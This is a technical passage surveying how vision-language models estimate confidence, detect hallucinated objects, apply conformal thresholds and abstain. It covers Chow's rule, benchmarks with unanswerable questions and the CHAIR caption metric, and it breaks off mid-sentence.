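The simplest measure of confidence is the average probability of the tokens in the answer. A user without access to these probabilities can ask the model for a numerical confidence rating instead. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two measures on the same answers, using 100 food photographs, each with four answer options and 18 degraded versions. The AUROCs below are calculated over answers.

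| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 90.4% | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, compressed to 4 bits | 88.8% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, compressed to 4 bits | 93.5% | 0.98 | 0.69 |

The uncompressed 2B model's stated confidence was better calibrated than its token probability, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.011 compared with 0.053, but the stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Compression lowered the model's accuracy by only 1.6 points, but it made token probability much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

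These AUROCs are less certain than they look, because all the pictures derive from the same 100 photographs and the models made few errors. In the other study, the AUROC of 0.92 for token probability on clear photographs was calculated with only one wrong answer. In severe darkness, the same 2B model was right 22% of the time in one study and 60% in the other, possibly because the prompt or the scoring rule differed.

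Token probability does much worse on longer text, perhaps because a low probability can reflect an unusual choice of words as well as a doubtful fact. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, split models' descriptions of photographs into single claims and scored each claim in several ways. For the yes/no check, they asked the same model whether the claim was true and computed

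P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

This is the yes/no margin converted into a probability. Hidden-state stability measures how similar the model's internal representations of the claim are in the middle and late layers. The table shows each score's AUROC for separating true claims from false ones.

| Model | Token probability | Hidden-state stability | Yes/no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
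| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The yes/no check was best for all five models. It takes one more pass per claim, but the answer often contradicts what the model has just written.

Training can improve a model's stated confidence. Xiao and colleagues trained a model to give separate confidences for its visual perception and its reasoning, and penalised the squared difference between its overall confidence and the correctness of its answer. Across 13 benchmarks, the average AUROC of Qwen3-VL-4B rose from 0.524 to 0.763 and its ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.098. Accuracy also rose, from 52% to 73%, so the AUROCs before and after training were computed on different sets of answers. The best competing training method reached an AUROC of 0.694.

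Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested what this improved confidence depends on. On mathematical questions with pictures, they replaced the model's description of the picture with a different one and measured how much its confidence changed. The change was negligible in about 40% of cases for the original 4B model and in 82–90% for the retrained one. The retrained model also wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in 57% of its answers, but its confidence did not consistently drop afterwards.

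Confidence that doesn't depend on the model's own description can still be useful, since the picture and the question may be enough to indicate that a problem is hard. This would explain how the retrained model ranks its answers fairly well. But such confidence is unlikely to reveal an error in a single attempt, such as misreading a label the model usually reads correctly.

### Agreement across samples

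A model that is guessing may give different answers each time. Semantic entropy measures this variation. The evaluator samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

entropy = −Σ s_j ln s_j

where s_j is the weight of meaning j. If all ten samples report a polyp, the entropy is 0. If eight report a polyp and two an ulcer, and the samples count equally, it is 0.50. For a one-word "yes" or "no", sampling only gives a rough estimate of a probability that the logits already contain, so the method is mainly useful for longer answers.

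In *HEDGE*, Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025) tested semantic entropy on medical images, using another language model to judge which answers were hallucinated. On endoscopy questions, it detected Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.74–0.88 and MedGemma-4B's with an AUROC of 0.52–0.71, depending on the prompt and how the answers were grouped. With only one sampled answer, the entropy is always zero, so the AUROC is 0.5. On a set of radiology questions, the gains from adding samples levelled off after 10–15.

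Agreement between sampled answers can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. *DOUBT*, a paper on detecting hallucinations, attributes such repeated errors to a visual component that is weaker than the language component. If a model tends to mention a chair whenever it describes a kitchen, ten samples may all include a chair that isn't in the image, and the entropy will then be zero.

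### Comparison with and without the picture

If a claim depends on the picture, it should become less probable when the picture disappears. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, score each claim as

score = ℓ(picture) − ℓ(black image)

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the claim's tokens. Contrastive decoding uses a similar subtraction to choose words, but here it only ranks finished claims. On 1,440 claims about objects, half of them true, the score had an AUROC of 0.838 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 0.808 for ℓ(picture) alone.

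The gain is small, and the score does worse on harder claims. On POPE's adversarial split, its AUROC was 0.73 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.64 for Qwen3-VL and 0.57 for LLaVA-NeXT. By contrast, the yes/no margins that Jayakumar and Thilak recorded for LLaVA-1.5-7B on that split imply an AUROC of about 0.92. As in the experiment by Atabuzzaman and colleagues, asking the model directly seems to work better than measuring how probable a sentence is.

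A black image is also the wrong comparison for some claims. Blacking out the picture makes "the cup is left of the plate" and "the cup is right of the plate" less probable by similar amounts, and the AUROC for such claims was 0.57. Xu and colleagues raised the AUROC to 0.77 by comparing the picture with its mirror image, in which the true claim becomes false. Turning pictures upside down to test "above" and "below" gave an AUROC of 0.50, probably because the model rarely encounters upside-down scenes.

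### Detectors that use internal states

Some detectors look for signs of hallucination in the model's logits, attention or hidden states as it writes. In *Diverging Towards Hallucination*, Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025) trained a small network to estimate, from the logits of each of the first ten tokens, the probability p that the answer is reliable. Their detector adds up the log-odds:

Λ = Σ ln [p / (1 − p)]

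Λ, which sums evidence across tokens, had an AUROC on average 9.4 points higher than that of a probe on the first token alone, and 12.1 points higher than that from asking the model whether its answer was true. The sum treats the tokens as independent evidence, but each token depends on the ones before it. Λ therefore probably overstates certainty, though it may still rank answers well. The tests used older models such as LLaVA-1.5.

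A detector can have a high AUROC without using the picture. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven detectors on captions by six models, along with a rule that uses only an object's position in the caption and treats later objects as more suspect. This rule had an average AUROC of 0.797, against 0.813 for the best detector. It works because models tend to invent objects towards the end of a caption, after mentioning the obvious ones.

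Two of the detectors were largely versions of this rule. One measures a word's attention to the picture, and the other measures its attention to the earlier words of the caption. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the researchers either deleted the sentences before an object's mention, which moved it earlier in the caption, or replaced them with irrelevant text, which left it in roughly the same place. Position accounted for 93% and 98% of the drop in these two detectors' scores after deletion.

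Chen and colleagues then separated the hallucinations by their likely source. They gave the model its own caption with a gray image and checked whether it would still predict the invented object. If it did, they counted the error as language-based. On these errors, all five detectors that use internal states clearly outperformed the two that use only output probabilities. On errors that depended on the picture, the internal-state detectors had no consistent advantage, so their strong overall results come mostly from language-based errors.

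To test whether a detector uses the picture, the evaluator can also replace the picture with a gray image, keep the original caption and labels, and recompute the detector's scores. A detector that relies on the picture should fall to chance. The two attention-based detectors kept most of their performance, while the output probabilities and a detector based on the image's internal representations fell to chance or below. Results varied somewhat between models, and a few detectors responded to both position and picture.

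Another useful test is to change the order in which a caption describes objects. When asked to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, LLaVA-1.5-13B invented objects earlier in the caption, and the attention-based detectors fell to near chance. A blind user who wants to know about small hazards could easily make such a request.

The remaining signals are worth combining. A classifier that used all seven detectors and word position reached an AUROC of 0.89 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 0.06 higher than position alone. Most of the improvement came from detectors that depend less on position, including the simple output probabilities.

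### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods use labelled cases to choose a threshold on a confidence score so that errors stay below a chosen limit. They make no assumption about the shape of the score's distributions. Xu and colleagues count the false claims among those above each threshold, compute an upper bound on their true share, and take the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If n accepted claims include no false ones, the bound at 90% confidence is

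1 − 0.1^(1/n)

To certify an error rate of at most 5% among accepted claims, the evaluator needs at least 45 accepted claims without an error. Trying 17 thresholds on the same data makes a lucky result more likely, and a standard correction for this raises the minimum to 101.

The guarantee covers future claims drawn from the same population as the labelled ones. With at least 90% probability over the choice of labelled claims, at most 5% of the asserted claims will be false in the long run. The guarantee doesn't apply to any single answer, and claims about small objects could be false much more often than claims about large ones. It also doesn't improve the ranking, because the threshold still selects a point on the same ROC curve. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method could certify only 14% of claims about objects at a 5% limit on false claims, and 23% at a 10% limit.

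Atabuzzaman and colleagues limit the average share of false claims per response and count a response as having none if the method removed all its claims. A method can therefore have a low error rate even if most claims in the remaining responses are false. On invoices, filtering by token probability emptied 92 of LLaVA-1.5's 100 test responses and gave an error rate of 0.070, well below the guaranteed limit of 0.17. By the paper's definition, the false share in the other eight responses must have averaged about 88%. The yes/no check emptied only 40 responses and had a similar error rate of 0.075, which implies an average false share of about 13% in the other 60.

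A change in the base rate is enough to break a guarantee. If π is the share of pictures that contain a chair, the share of "yes" answers that are false is

(1 − π)FA / [πH + (1 − π)FA]

Model A has a hit rate (H) of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate (FA) of 0.16. When half the pictures contain a chair, 16% of its claims that a chair is present are false. When only one in ten pictures contains a chair, 63% of those claims are false, even though the model and its threshold are the same.

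Changing the score after choosing the threshold has a similar effect. Xu and colleagues let the model examine enlarged parts of the picture and kept the highest score. This improved the ranking but also raised the scores of some false claims. With the old threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in all 300 random splits of the data. When they chose a new threshold using the new scores and enlarged the picture only for borderline claims, the guarantee held and they could certify 32% of claims at the 10% limit. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that changing the temperature or degree of compression can also invalidate a threshold, even when the questions stay the same.

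Wrong labels can make the method too strict or too lenient. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels at random, the threshold rose and the share of emptied responses increased from 25% to 77%. Label errors that all go in one direction are more dangerous. With POPE's original labels, which mark some absent objects as present, the method would count some false claims as true and could set the threshold too low.

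Degrading an image may or may not increase a model's errors on the questions it chooses to answer. Ferdous set a confidence threshold for each model so that it answered 90% of the questions about clear photographs, then kept that threshold for degraded photographs. In severe glare, the compressed 2B model's error rate on the questions it answered rose from 2% to 18%. The 7B model made no errors above its threshold in any condition, because its confidence fell as image quality fell. No conformal guarantee would have predicted this difference, since the degraded photographs come from a different population than the clear ones.

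Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, try to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to labelled cases that resemble the new question. On MMLU, a text benchmark, their method was more reliable than the standard one when the subject changed. It can help only if the labelled data include some cases like the new ones, so a threshold based entirely on well-lit photographs would still need new labels for dark ones.

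## Abstention as a third answer

A model that can only answer "yes" or "no" has to choose even when the evidence that an image contains a chair falls exactly on its threshold. Abstention gives the model two thresholds. It answers "yes" above the upper threshold, answers "no" below the lower one, and abstains between them. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Moving the thresholds further apart lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the answers the model is more confident in are more likely to be correct.

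### Chow's rule

The right width for the gap depends on the penalty for declining. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and λ for declining. If p is the probability that a chair is present given the evidence, the expected penalty is 1 − p for "yes", p for "no" and λ for declining. When λ is below 0.5, the model minimizes its expected penalty by answering "yes" if p is above 1 − λ, answering "no" if p is below λ, and declining in between. It therefore declines whenever the chance that its better guess is wrong exceeds λ. This is Chow's rule, from C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. If λ is 0.5 or more, the model should never decline, because its better guess is wrong at most half the time.

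To find the thresholds, measure the evidence x from the midpoint, so that present cases average d′/2 and absent cases −d′/2. With equal spreads and equal base rates, the log-odds that a chair is present are

½(x + d′/2)² − ½(x − d′/2)² = d′x

The rule switches between answering and declining where these log-odds equal ±ln[(1 − λ)/λ], so the thresholds are at

x = ±ln[(1 − λ)/λ] / d′

With λ = 0.1, the logarithm is ln 9, or about 2.20. A model with a d′ of 2 should therefore abstain when the evidence lies within 1.10 standard deviations of the midpoint.

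| d′ | False alarms if it must answer | False alarms if it may decline | Cases declined | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.3% | 95% | 7% |
| 2 | 16% | 1.8% | 52% | 4% |
| 3 | 7% | 1.3% | 21% | 2% |

Model A, whose d′ is 2, cuts its false alarms from 16% to about 2% by abstaining on about half of all cases. At a d′ of 3, false alarms are about 1% and the model abstains on a fifth of cases. Abstention leaves most cases answered only when discrimination is good, and at a d′ of 1 the model answers almost none.

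A model with high overall coverage can still decline most pictures of one kind. If only one picture in ten contains a chair, both of Model A's thresholds move up by 1.10. The model then declines 21% of all pictures, but 73% of those that contain a chair.

The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. In the kitchen example where margins average +3 with a chair and +1 without, a model that treats its raw margin as the log-odds answers "yes" above +2.20 and "no" below −2.20. It declines to answer for 55% of the kitchens, about as many as a calibrated model would, but it reports a chair in 12% of those without one, compared with 1.8% for the calibrated model. It abstains over the wrong range of margins, so it declines to judge many kitchens it could have judged correctly.

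### Declining, denying and refusing

Four replies other than "yes" are easy to confuse:

- "No" is a claim that the chair is absent.
- "I can't tell" describes the evidence. The chair may be there, but the picture does not settle it.
- A refusal has some other cause. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, separate refusals of harmful requests from abstention for lack of evidence. Audio models that decline questions their recording could answer are another example.
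- "The question has no answer" is a claim about the question, such as "What colour is the chair?" when there is no chair.

A scorer that counts the last three together will rate a model that refuses everything as very cautious.

Uncertainty about a visible object and an unanswerable question also produce different signals. A dark shape under a table gives evidence close to the yes/no threshold, so the margin is small. A bright photograph of an empty kitchen gives strong evidence that there is no chair, so a question about the chair's colour has no answer. A model that declined only when its margin was small would not decline here. It also has to check the question's premise against the picture, which is a separate detection problem.

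### Why most tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models keep guessing partly because most tests reward it. Under the usual scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a fabrication.

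Their remedy is to tell the model in the prompt that each error loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. This is Chow's rule with λ = 1 − t. Compared with a right answer, declining forfeits 1 point and an error forfeits 1/(1 − t), and the ratio of the two is 1 − t.

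Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) develop the argument further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and test a simple fix on 4,326 text-only factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The shares below are calculated from the published scores with and without a 1-point penalty, and each cell gives the value before and after the fix.

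| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The fix removed far more wrong answers than right ones, yet it lowered accuracy for all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, all four scores rose, and GPT-5's went from 0.05 to 0.28.

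### Objections to the scoring argument

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument that benchmark scoring encourages guessing, but adds that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward model trained on their judgments passes this preference on, so new benchmark rules would not remove all the pressure to guess.

There is also little direct evidence that scoring causes the guessing. The experiment with four models shows that a penalty changes which method looks better, but it does not compare models trained under different scoring rules, which would be necessary to test the causal claim.

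Stating the penalty is not enough either. Kalai and colleagues found that, without the fix, all four models scored below zero when the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, and would have done better by declining every question. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough, so they need better confidence estimates as well as better incentives.

Kalai and colleagues also concede that sorting replies into correct, wrong and declined leaves out hedged answers and treats trivial and dangerous errors alike. They add that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model that adjusts well to stated penalties may still guess in ordinary use.

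*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a theorem by Xu and others (2024) that no language model can agree with a computable truth on every input. The theorem limits what a model can get right, but abstention can still prevent errors. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, if that reply does not count as one.

The other half of their 2025 paper applies less well to images. It shows that a model trained to imitate text will make errors at least roughly twice as often when generating text as when judging whether a statement is valid. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays before any further training. This does not explain why a model would invent a chair in a photograph, because the model does not have to remember whether the chair is there.

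### Benchmarks with unanswerable questions

Detection theory applies to abstention itself if the signal is that a question has no answer. The correct-abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions the model declines, and the false-abstention rate is the share of answerable ones it declines. These two rates give a d′ and a c for abstention, and a positive c means the model is biased toward answering.

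Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, made 2,095 multiple-choice questions unanswerable in three ways. They removed the correct option from 820 questions, gave 919 the options from a different question, and paired 356 with an unrelated picture. On their benchmark, MM-UPD, a model gets credit only if it answers the original question correctly and declines to answer the altered version. LLaVA-1.5-13B got 74% of the originals right but managed both for only 0.6% of the questions with the correct option removed, compared with 49% for GPT-4V. Adding "None of the above" as an option raised LLaVA-1.5-13B to 39% but lowered LLaVA-NeXT-34B from 53% to 30%, so the effect of adding this option depends heavily on the model.

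*UNK-VQA* (2023) has about 10,000 questions with five types of alteration, including replaced nouns and mismatched pictures. The models tested, including GPT-4V, did much worse on it than on ordinary questions about pictures.

Alterations can leave traces, as they did in Luo and colleagues' edited photographs. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) trained a probe to predict, without access to the picture, whether a question was answerable. It was right 90% of the time on MM-UPD but only 54% on UNK-VQA. Some of the 90% is legitimate, because options that belong to another question are recognisable from the text alone. Still, a high score on MM-UPD may be weak evidence about a model's vision.

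### Choosing "none of the above"

*Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces HumbleBench, a set of 22,831 questions about objects, relations and attributes in pictures. Each question has four concrete options and "None of the above", which is the correct answer to 14.6% of the questions. Four team members checked every question against its picture.

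Of the 27 models, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy, 77%, but chose "None of the above" for only 52% of the questions where that was the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 52%, with a false-abstention rate of about 5%, which gives a d′ of 1.7 and a c of 0.8. Recognition and abstention do not improve together. Qwen3-VL-235B, for example, was the best at picking the right concrete option (83%), but when all four concrete options were wrong, it rejected them only 35% of the time. Five human annotators rejected them considerably more reliably than any model, although they were no better at recognition.

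A prompt that encouraged caution mostly lowered the threshold for abstaining. Averaged over 20 open models, correct abstentions rose from 26% to 37% and false abstentions from 5% to 11%. The average c fell from 1.27 to 0.86, while d′ went from 1.15 to 1.02. Overall accuracy dropped from 65% to 61%. Balanced accuracy for abstention rose from 60% to 63%, even though d′ did not rise.

The original threshold was close to the best one for accuracy. When the models chose a concrete option for an answerable question, they were right about 75% of the time. A model that wants the most correct answers should therefore choose "None of the above" when its probability exceeds 0.75 times the probability that one of the other options is right. With a d′ of 1.15, this puts the threshold at

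[ln(0.854/0.146) + ln 0.75] / 1.15 ≈ 1.3

The average c across the 20 models was 1.27. The scoring argument predicts this for models that developers have selected for accuracy, but the average is weak evidence about any one model.

### Answering directly and judging answerability

He and Chen's own benchmark, VAD-R, uses unedited photographs. Half of its 1,852 questions are answerable, and He and Chen removed questions whose wording revealed whether they were answerable. A manual check of 100 test questions found 93% of the annotations accurate. They asked each model the questions first without mentioning abstention, then with an instruction to judge whether the question was answerable.

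| Models | Prompt | Correct abstentions | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 open | Answer the question | 11% | 0% |
| 8 open | Judge answerability | 78% | 23% |
| 3 closed | Answer the question | 16% | 2% |
| 3 closed | Judge answerability | 95% | 32% |

Much of the difference is a change of threshold, since false abstentions rise too. For the closed models, d′ also rises from about 1.1 to 2.1, though the 1.1 figure depends on about nine false abstentions. He and Chen found that the two kinds of question could be separated using Qwen2.5-VL-3B's internal state, with an AUROC of 0.90, while the model was answering directly. The model may not check a question's premise unless the prompt raises the issue, as with questions that presuppose absent sounds.

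Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) report a similar pattern for video in *TRAPSBench*. They simulated 1,404 pairs of physical scenes, such as balls falling through pegs. One video in each pair has a definite answer. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops before a chaotic motion has finished, or the question is faulty. Their score multiplies accuracy on the answerable videos by the correct-abstention rate minus the false-abstention rate, so a model that always abstains or never abstains scores zero.

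The best of 16 models scored 0.292 when the prompt didn't mention abstaining and 0.568 when it told the model to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. The table gives the rates without and with this instruction, and the d′ calculated from them.

| Model | Correct abstentions | False abstentions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 30% → 86% | 1.5% → 4.9% | 1.6 → 2.7 |
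| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% → 57% | 0.6% → 1.4% | 1.2 → 2.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% | 1.7 → 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% → 39% | 1.1% → 8.9% | 1.7 → 1.1 |

The instruction seems to lead the two large models to use evidence they had not been using in their answers. It makes the two small models decline more often without becoming more selective about which questions they decline, as the cautious prompt did on HumbleBench.

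The models also declined questions with false premises much more often than questions that lacked visual evidence. Without the instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 58% of the questions with a false premise, such as a ball colour that did not exist, but only 10% of those about videos that stopped too early. Part of this gap may arise because a question about an unfinished video could be read as a request for a prediction. But when Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 unsupported answers from each of six models, 87–99% of the answers described events that the video did not show.

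### Hidden objects and misleading views

In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied how much of a target object was visible in simulated rooms by placing furniture between it and the camera. They asked about the target's position, distance and size. These questions had no answer if less than 5% of the target was visible. The prompt always offered "Cannot determine" as an option.

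The reported metrics are precision (the share of abstentions that were correct) and recall (the correct-abstention rate, or the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained). No model exceeded 55% on both. Since 22% of the questions were unanswerable, the false-abstention rate is recall × (0.22/0.78) × (1 − precision)/precision. The last three columns are calculated from these values.

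| Model | Precision | Recall | False abstentions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 51% | 9% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 49% | 14% | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 64% | 25% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50% | 46% | 13% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45% | 42% | 14% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 8% | 1% | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
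| InternVL3-8B | 54% | 8% | 2% | 0.7 | 1.7 |

GPT-4o declines 64% of the unanswerable questions and GPT-5-mini declines 8%, mostly because their thresholds for answering differ. Every model is poor at discriminating answerable from unanswerable questions, and at a d′ of about 1 no threshold gives both good coverage and few errors.

Zhang and colleagues also moved the camera so that the smaller of two similar objects looked larger. Most models judged size by the misleading appearance and rarely declined to answer. Probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B could barely decode which object was physically larger, so the model seems to lack the evidence here rather than fail to use it. A second picture was the better remedy, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct answers from 25% to 51%.

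### Steering and training models to decline

The simplest way to get more abstentions is to ask for them, but this can sharply reduce coverage. On UNK-VQA, Hasanov and colleagues' abstention prompt raised LLaVA-1.6-Mistral's correct abstentions from 33% to 94%, but the model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 38% to 6%.

Their alternative, Dr. No, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. They looked for features that were active when the model correctly declined to answer and others that were active when it answered correctly. While the model processes the prompt, Dr. No strengthens three of the abstention features and weakens three of the answering features. The adjustment is stronger if the abstention features are already active. Correct abstentions rose from 33.2% to 50.3%, but accuracy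 on answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 31.5%, a loss of about one correct answer in six.

Adding a constant to the logit of the "Unanswerable" option only moves the threshold, which makes it a useful comparison for feature steering. At almost the same accuracy on answerable questions (31.2%), it gave 43.3% correct abstentions, seven points lower than feature steering. This difference suggests that steering made the model somewhat more selective.

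The result depends on why the question has no answer. When MM-UPD paired questions with unrelated pictures, steering by Hasanov and colleagues raised the share of pairs in which the model got both versions right from 53% to 58%, while the constant lowered it to 40%. When the correct option was removed, steering reached only 30%, compared with 37.5% for the constant and 41% for a cutoff on the answer's log-probability. Detecting an unrelated picture therefore seems to require a different signal from detecting a missing option.

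He and Chen's Rep2Act uses the evidence more directly by training the model to first produce a token for "answerable" or "unanswerable" and then make the rest of its reply agree with it. With this training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's share of correct decisions to answer or decline on VAD-R rose from 57% to 86%. That leaves 41 wrong decisions among 300 questions, so the model declined at most 41 of the 150 answerable ones, or 27%.

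Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on simulated rooms and tested it on questions about hidden objects in rooms it had not been trained on. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 53% to 75%, and its correct abstentions rose from 69% to 95%. On the misleading views, the fine-tuned model learned to recognise them but not to work out the correct answer. It stopped giving the answers that appearances suggested, but it declined 86% of the questions and answered only 14% correctly.

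Reinforcement learning can build Chow's rule into the reward, for example by giving 1 for a right answer, t for declining and 0 for an error. A model that maximized this reward would decline whenever its chance of being right was below t. At t = 0.9 and a d′ of 2, it would still decline about half the cases. Early in training, the same reward may teach a model to decline everything and never improve its answers. If the model is right half the time and can't yet tell which answers are right, declining everything scores 0.75 per question at t = 0.75, while answering everything scores 0.5.

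*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) lists SAVOR as a method that includes abstention in the reward. TAPS avoids this by using reinforcement learning only for accuracy and leaving the decision to decline to a separate confidence estimator. It also compares methods at the same coverage, which shows whether a gain comes from better answers or from better selection of which questions to answer.

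Zhang's own method, ReFrain, uses a probe on the logits of the first token to score whether a question is answerable. If the score is below a threshold, the method replaces the answer with "None of the above". Zhang sets the threshold on separate pictures to keep the number of correct answers lost within a set limit. The results below are for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions.

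| Method | Correct abstentions | Correct answers lost | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added abstention | 54.6% | – | – |
| ReFrain, budget of zero | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, budget of 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Same probe, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

CLIP-UP EmbLoRA retrains the model with an added signal for how well the picture and text match. The retrained model no longer correctly answers 62 questions that it got right before, although its net loss is only 21 correct answers.

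The three rows that use the probe differ only in their threshold. Moving from the 0.5% budget to the default threshold adds about 915 correct abstentions but discards 290 more correct answers. On this mix of questions, the 0.5% budget is better only if discarding a correct answer is more than about three times as bad as answering an unanswerable question.

On images from another collection, ReFrain with the 0.5% budget lost none of its correct answers on 912 answerable questions and declined 66% of the unanswerable ones. Ordinary refusal fine-tuning declined 71% of the unanswerable questions, lost four correct answers and corrected five errors. Here too, protecting every existing answer had a drawback, because ReFrain can only veto answers and so cannot correct errors.

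## Omissions and fabrications in free descriptions

A model that describes a photograph chooses what to mention. It can fabricate a chair or omit a real one, but captions have no well-defined false-alarm rate, because nobody can list everything a photograph lacks. If an evaluator uses a list of 80 objects, three of which are in the picture, and the caption invents one of the others, the false-alarm rate is 1/77, or 1.3%. Adding 80 absent objects that no caption would mention roughly halves the rate for the same caption. Evaluators therefore count false claims per description, or the share of claims that are false.

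Omissions are harder to interpret than misses. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) points out that captions are summaries, so nobody expects them to cover everything. A model may leave out a cup because the evidence for it is weak, because the model's threshold for mentioning objects is high, or because the cup doesn't matter. The paper also cites a study in which some visually impaired people preferred fuller captions and others preferred more accurate ones.

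### Free-response analysis

Radiologists who mark suspicious spots on a scan face the same problem. A scan may contain several lesions or none, and a false mark could go almost anywhere. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* explains that ordinary ROC analysis needs one yes/no judgement per case, whereas free-response ROC analysis works with individual lesions. The free-response curve plots the share of lesions found against the average number of false marks per case as the confidence required for a mark changes. The share can't exceed 1, but the number of false marks has no upper limit, as *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of low-dose CT scans, notes.

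In a caption, real objects correspond to lesions and invented objects to false marks. Suppose a model describes two photographs, each containing four real objects, and a check assigns a confidence score to each object it names. In the first, the model names a table (0.95), a sink (0.90), a clock (0.40) and an invented chair (0.55), and omits a kettle. In the second, it names a desk (0.92), a lamp (0.70), a cup (0.35) and an invented keyboard (0.45), and omits a book.

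| Lowest confidence kept | Real objects covered | Invented objects per caption | Share of named objects that are invented | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 of 8 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 6 of 8 | 1 | 25% | 100% |

Plotting coverage against invented objects per caption gives three points on the free-response curve. This curve stops at a coverage of 6 of 8 objects because the model never named the kettle or the book, whereas an ordinary ROC curve always reaches the top right corner. The free-response curve also has no d′, so the natural way to compare two models is by their coverage at the same number of invented objects per caption.

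Crowded photographs count for more because they contribute more objects. Radiology has a weighted version of the analysis that gives every patient the same total weight, and evaluators could weight photographs the same way. The analogy with radiology is weaker in another respect, because each word in a caption depends on the ones before it, so deleting a chair from a finished caption doesn't show what a stricter model would have written.

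### Why short captions score well

The last two columns of the table are the two versions of CHAIR, the measure that Rohrbach and colleagues introduced:

CHAIR_i = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with an invented object / all captions

Their program matches the words of a caption, including synonyms, to the 80 kinds of object in COCO. An object counts as real if it appears in either COCO's labels for the picture or a human-written caption of it. They needed both sources because people leave objects out of captions and the labels cover only some of what people call a "table".

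Neither version counts omissions, so a model can improve its score by writing less. If each object mentioned is false with probability q, independently of the others, a caption with n objects has

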